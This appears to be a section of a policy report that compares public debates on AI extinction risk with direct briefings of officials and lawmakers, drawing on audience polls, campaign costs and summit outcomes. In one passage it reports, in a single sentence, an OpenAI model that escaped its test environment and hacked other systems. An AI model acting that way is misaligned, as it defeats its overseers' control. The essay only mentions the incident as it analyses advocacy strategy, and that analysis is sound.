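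Barten's package contains about twelve articles, so each would need between about 150 and 215 readers, which *TIME* can surely provide. Survey participants are paid to read to the end, whereas ordinary readers often aren't interested enough to finish. Even if only one in ten ordinary readers read as carefully as the participants, at most 26,000 people would need to open an article in the package.

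An event is therefore an inefficient way to persuade the people in the hall. The argument for holding one depends on who attends and who reports on it. Since no press reports could be found, that argument rests mainly on the guests, especially the seven journalists the organisers announced for the four panels. If one of them later wrote a well-informed article because of the debate, it could reach more people than all four audiences together. Nobody appears to have compared what these journalists wrote before and after the talks. The Observatory's articles in *TIME* are not evidence of such an effect, since at least one of them appeared before the first summit talk.

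### Measured effects of live events

Other organisers have polled their audiences. In June 2023, at a debate in Canada's Munk Debates series, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun of Meta and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Von Wendt (2023), who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, reported their loss with some dismay in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, support was 61% by the first report and 64% by the official tally.

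The voting system had failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. The three-point fall could easily be noise. Still, the vote makes it doubtful that two of the most prominent speakers in the field can reliably win over an audience when capable opponents are on the stage. The organisers of the AI Summit Talks never announced such opponents.

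*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin for about 35. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges. The mean rose by 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

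Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Attendees had chosen to come to an evening about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. The study does not show whether the changes lasted.

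If the Conway Hall audience had responded as the Harvard one did, about 80 of the 250 people would have raised their estimate of the risk, at a cost of around $245 each. The result for newcomers is more encouraging, but events with such titles attract few of them. At Harvard only 16 of the 89 knew little or nothing about the arguments beforehand, and the Observatory's viewers seem to have been similar, judging by the questions from May 2024.

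### Awareness without mobilisation

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* objects to campaigns like the Observatory's on the grounds that people can learn that AI might cause extinction without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and his co-authors point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the Bletchley summit and several famous open letters. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives.

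Extinction did worst of the six themes overall in their message test, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Respondents repeatedly chose from sets of four messages, so the test measures only how the messages compared with one another.

Extinction may work better at the end of an argument for AI safety than at the beginning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups the messaging consultancy held in July and August 2026. Conservatives and liberals of both sexes responded well to a case for safety rules that started with jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and the incident was fresh in people's minds. The speakers at Bletchley in 2023 had no such incident to cite.

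In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested another common objection, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. People who saw headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. The paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is stronger evidence than the Observatory's surveys because the researchers compared groups that had seen different headlines.

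It does not settle the matter for governments. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a summit lasts only a few days and officials have limited time and money. Martin's objection was about these limits. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies exploited every day.

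## Public talks compared with working through officials

Because officials have little time, several organisations that share the Observatory's concerns approach them directly. This work has left more written records at the summits than the talks have, but its effect is often just as hard to determine.

### Draft text and a seat in the room

In September 2023 Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute addressed *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) to Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan. The document contains much of what the British government would need to run a summit, including a draft declaration, a programme with suggested speakers, a list of experts and a plan for the months afterwards.

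The governments adopted a milder text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). In it, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, much as the institute had suggested, and agreed to meet again in 2024. The next summit took place that May, the month the institute had proposed. But the countries left out the most demanding parts of the draft: compulsory independent audits before the release of dangerous systems, limits on openly publishing powerful models, and a working group to design a new global agency. They preferred to cooperate through existing international bodies.

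The overlap is weak evidence of influence, since the British government had already set similar aims before the institute wrote.

The institute also got a seat, though few were available. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, expected around 100 attendees, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's list for Bletchley has 46 academic and civil society organisations, and its *AI Seoul Summit participants list* (2024) has only nine. Both lists include the institute but not the Observatory.

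A seat did not give the institute much power over the agenda in Paris. In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), it asked for a session on losing control of AI and a live demonstration of dangerous capabilities. It also wanted companies to submit their safety frameworks well before the summit so that others could examine them. France evidently did not take up this last request in full, given RUSI's complaint about the missing follow-up. Despite its connections, the institute was no better able than the Observatory to keep France focused on these risks.

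For the New Delhi summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026) grouped its main aims under the host's headings of people, planet and progress, and recommended energy-efficient AI under "planet". It also asked for a closed-door briefing for senior officials on how attackers had used AI. In 2023 the institute had told Sunak that it worked on "catastrophic and existential risks", but in its letter to Narendra Modi it wrote of "extreme large-scale risks", and mentioned loss of control as one item among many.

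### Private meetings on the host's terms

More than four months before the New Delhi summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held a closed-door discussion in the city with the think tanks Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. India's technology ministry made it an official pre-summit event. The Indian government's principal scientific adviser and a senior ministry official attended, along with Stuart Russell, staff from Britain's AI safety institute and representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The initiative's director, Robert Trager, and a former adviser to the British prime minister met Indian officials separately and had informal dinners with members of parliament.

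The meeting had far more officials from the host government than any line-up announced for the AI Summit Talks. It is much less clear what the meeting achieved. The Oxford group said its findings would feed into the summit's outputs, but gave only a general summary of the discussion. Yadav and colleagues, whose think tank co-hosted the meeting, do not include it among the 22 events they expected to inform the leaders' declaration.

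Two of the three panels, on inclusion and on the future of work, were close to topics that became prominent at the summit. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, lists the labour market and the use of AI in particular sectors among the summit's key topics. But India had already made human capital and inclusion official themes, so the organisers of the private meeting were probably following the host's agenda.

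A host can also leave out the subject a guest cares about. On 19 and 20 October 2023, between the Observatory's two English events, St George's House, a meeting centre at Windsor Castle, held a consultation on the threats and opportunities of AI. Those who attended included an innovation fellow from 10 Downing Street, the head of the Ministry of Defence's AI centre, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was well known for studying existential risk. According to St George's House's *AI* (2023), the framework for discussion "consciously omitted" that risk.

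The group's report nevertheless took a position on machines escaping human control, a subject left off the agenda. It described human misuse of AI as a greater existential risk, and warned against planning only for long-term dangers. The consultation was not part of the Bletchley summit, and a two-day meeting cannot cover everything. Still, the report took this position even though the agenda had no place for anyone who came to argue that machines might escape control.

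### A report that governments commissioned

After Bletchley, governments gave Yoshua Bengio a more formal role, as chair of a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. More than 70 experts contributed to the interim version, including 32 nominees of governments and international bodies (Bengio, 2024, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). Britain provided the secretariat, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The interim report was ready for the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley. The full version followed in January 2025, with 100 experts and the backing of 30 countries, the OECD, the UN and the EU (Bello, 2025, *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*).

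The governments asked for no policy recommendations, and the interim report from Bengio's team makes none. It covers loss of control alongside bias, disinformation, job losses and other risks, and sets out where scientists disagree. Bengio says he delivered it in Seoul on 22 May 2024. The day before, he was scheduled to speak at the Observatory's online event. A public talk carried less official weight, but it let him say what he thought people should do, including proposing a way to build safer AI.

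Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the report at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes his speech and recommends using such official sources when talking to politicians.

### ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

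Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, briefed more than 70 members of Britain's national and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Many agreed to a 45-minute meeting after a cold message. She estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT.

She found that just saying AI could cause extinction put the burden of proof on her. Instead, she showed lawmakers a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. She then explained why those people were worried. One in three of the lawmakers later supported ControlAI's campaign publicly.

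*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. ControlAI had started 16 months earlier with no parliamentary contacts and used about three full-time advisers. It gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. The comparison comes from members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and the two campaigns asked politicians to endorse different things.

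The article also gives a success rate of about 48.5% for meetings with lawmakers who were not already supporters. At that rate, all 160 or so meetings would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so lawmakers presumably signed by email or before their meeting began, so the briefings alone do not explain the total.

The signatures also mean slightly less than they may seem to, because a politician can sign ControlAI's statement without personally expecting extinction. The statement notes that experts and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would endanger security, and calls for binding regulation.

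Two debates in the House of Lords nevertheless followed ControlAI's campaign, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. The campaign has mainly reached politicians outside the government. Over roughly the same period, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

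### Comparing the two strategies

ControlAI's three advisers worked about four years between them. If each cost $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the 125 signatures cost about $3,200 each. The same $400,000 would pay for 20 events at Barten's price, but the announced line-ups for the first four events included only two elected politicians.

Other insider work costs far more. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, spent $6.07 million in 2024 and ended the year with 30 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Only part of this went on summits. GovAI lent staff to Britain's technology ministry, attended the Seoul summit and supported Bengio's report. A small foundation that can afford a public debate cannot afford to keep a team of specialists ready for when a ministry needs them.

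| | AI Summit Talks | Direct work with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Up to a few hundred people who choose to come, plus journalists on the panel | A small group of officials, or one lawmaker at a time |
| Cost | About $20,000 an event | Several years of staff time for ControlAI's campaign; millions of dollars a year for GovAI |
| Speed | Two events in three weeks before Bletchley | Six months for Bengio's interim report; 16 months for ControlAI's 125 supporters |
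| Control of the message | Organisers choose the question and speakers, but reporters decide what to publish | Advisers choose their words, but hosts can limit the subject or forbid recommendations |
| Accountability | The public can attend or watch, and ask questions | The public can read published advice, but seldom learns what people said in private |
| Measuring results | Organisers can count the audience, but not easily trace its later influence | Campaigners can count signatures or compare drafts, but seldom prove what caused a decision |

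Private work is especially hard for outsiders to check. Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings, but lgonza found no equivalent data for meetings with MPs or ministers' special advisers. The public knows about ControlAI's briefings largely because ControlAI chose to write about them.

### The arguments for each

Barten argues for going to the public on the grounds that politicians will not solve a problem that voters do not see. García Martínez's experience supports him, since even her private briefings went better when she could show that the public cared. She took recent newspaper articles to her meetings, and lawmakers usually asked to keep them. She also used a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

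British climate policy is a stronger precedent. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. In lgonza's account, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem.

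Insiders can reply that public pressure may persuade a minister to act without telling the minister what to do. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, argues that governments often make major decisions about AI while short of staff and expertise. Someone has to decide which tests to require and what should happen when a system fails one. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Bello, Xue and colleagues, credits the summits' format and regular schedule with producing the Bletchley Declaration, companies' safety commitments and Bengio's report. Some of the co-authors are from the Future of Life Institute and GovAI, and were judging a process in which their own organisations took part.

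The insiders also worry that publicity can turn a technical subject into a partisan one. Parliament passed the 2008 climate law almost unanimously, but Conservative MPs later organised against the net zero target, and about 50 signed their letters over three years. Campaigning may not have caused the split, since the cost of the policies would have provoked opposition anyway. ControlAI speaks openly about extinction and has so far avoided such a split. Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs sponsored the shutdown amendment.

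Andrea Miotti, who posts under his first name, gives the best answer to the case for quiet expertise. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), he argues that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant as politics changes, unless people understand the danger and believe in it. The summits fit his argument, because an agreement that few voters know about is easy to drop. Governments agreed on a warning of catastrophe at Bletchley, and 15 months later the French hosts largely moved on to other things.

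### People who use both

Several of the Observatory's speakers were already insiders. In its 2023 advice, the Future of Life Institute had proposed Russell as the official summit's speaker on AI accidents and Bengio as its speaker on misuse. The UK government's list of attendees included both men's institutions and Conjecture, the Observatory's partner in 2023. Tegmark and Aguirre had addressed the advice to Donelan, the minister whom the Observatory later announced for its online event.

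Public campaigning can also help an organisation gain access to officials. In the letter to Sunak and Donelan, Tegmark and Aguirre pointed to their institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. They said that more than 30,000 people had joined the call and that it had led to hearings in the US Senate. The open letter probably helped the institute get the British government's attention.

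ControlAI now deliberately combines the two approaches. Connor Leahy, who spoke for Conjecture in 2023, directs ControlAI's work in the United States. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. Leahy, Miotti and Tegmark have also testified in the Canadian parliament, at hearings that Miotti attributes to ControlAI's work.

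The Observatory also does policy work. In late 2024 it proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an article in *TIME*. Countries that joined would promise to stop potentially unsafe AI training if AI came too close to escaping human control. A government that considers this unlikely could accept the treaty more easily than an immediate pause, because it would not expect to have to stop training. The difficulty is deciding when AI has come too close. The country with the most advanced systems would have the most to lose from stopping, and therefore the strongest reason to dispute that this point had been reached.

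Barten planned to spend the following year working out the best form for the treaty and how to get governments to adopt it. He estimated that a paper on the subject would cost about $18,000, slightly less than an event, and argued that the Observatory could take its findings straight to MPs and leading journalists. To turn the idea into a treaty, the Observatory would also need diplomats to negotiate the threshold and technical experts to define it.
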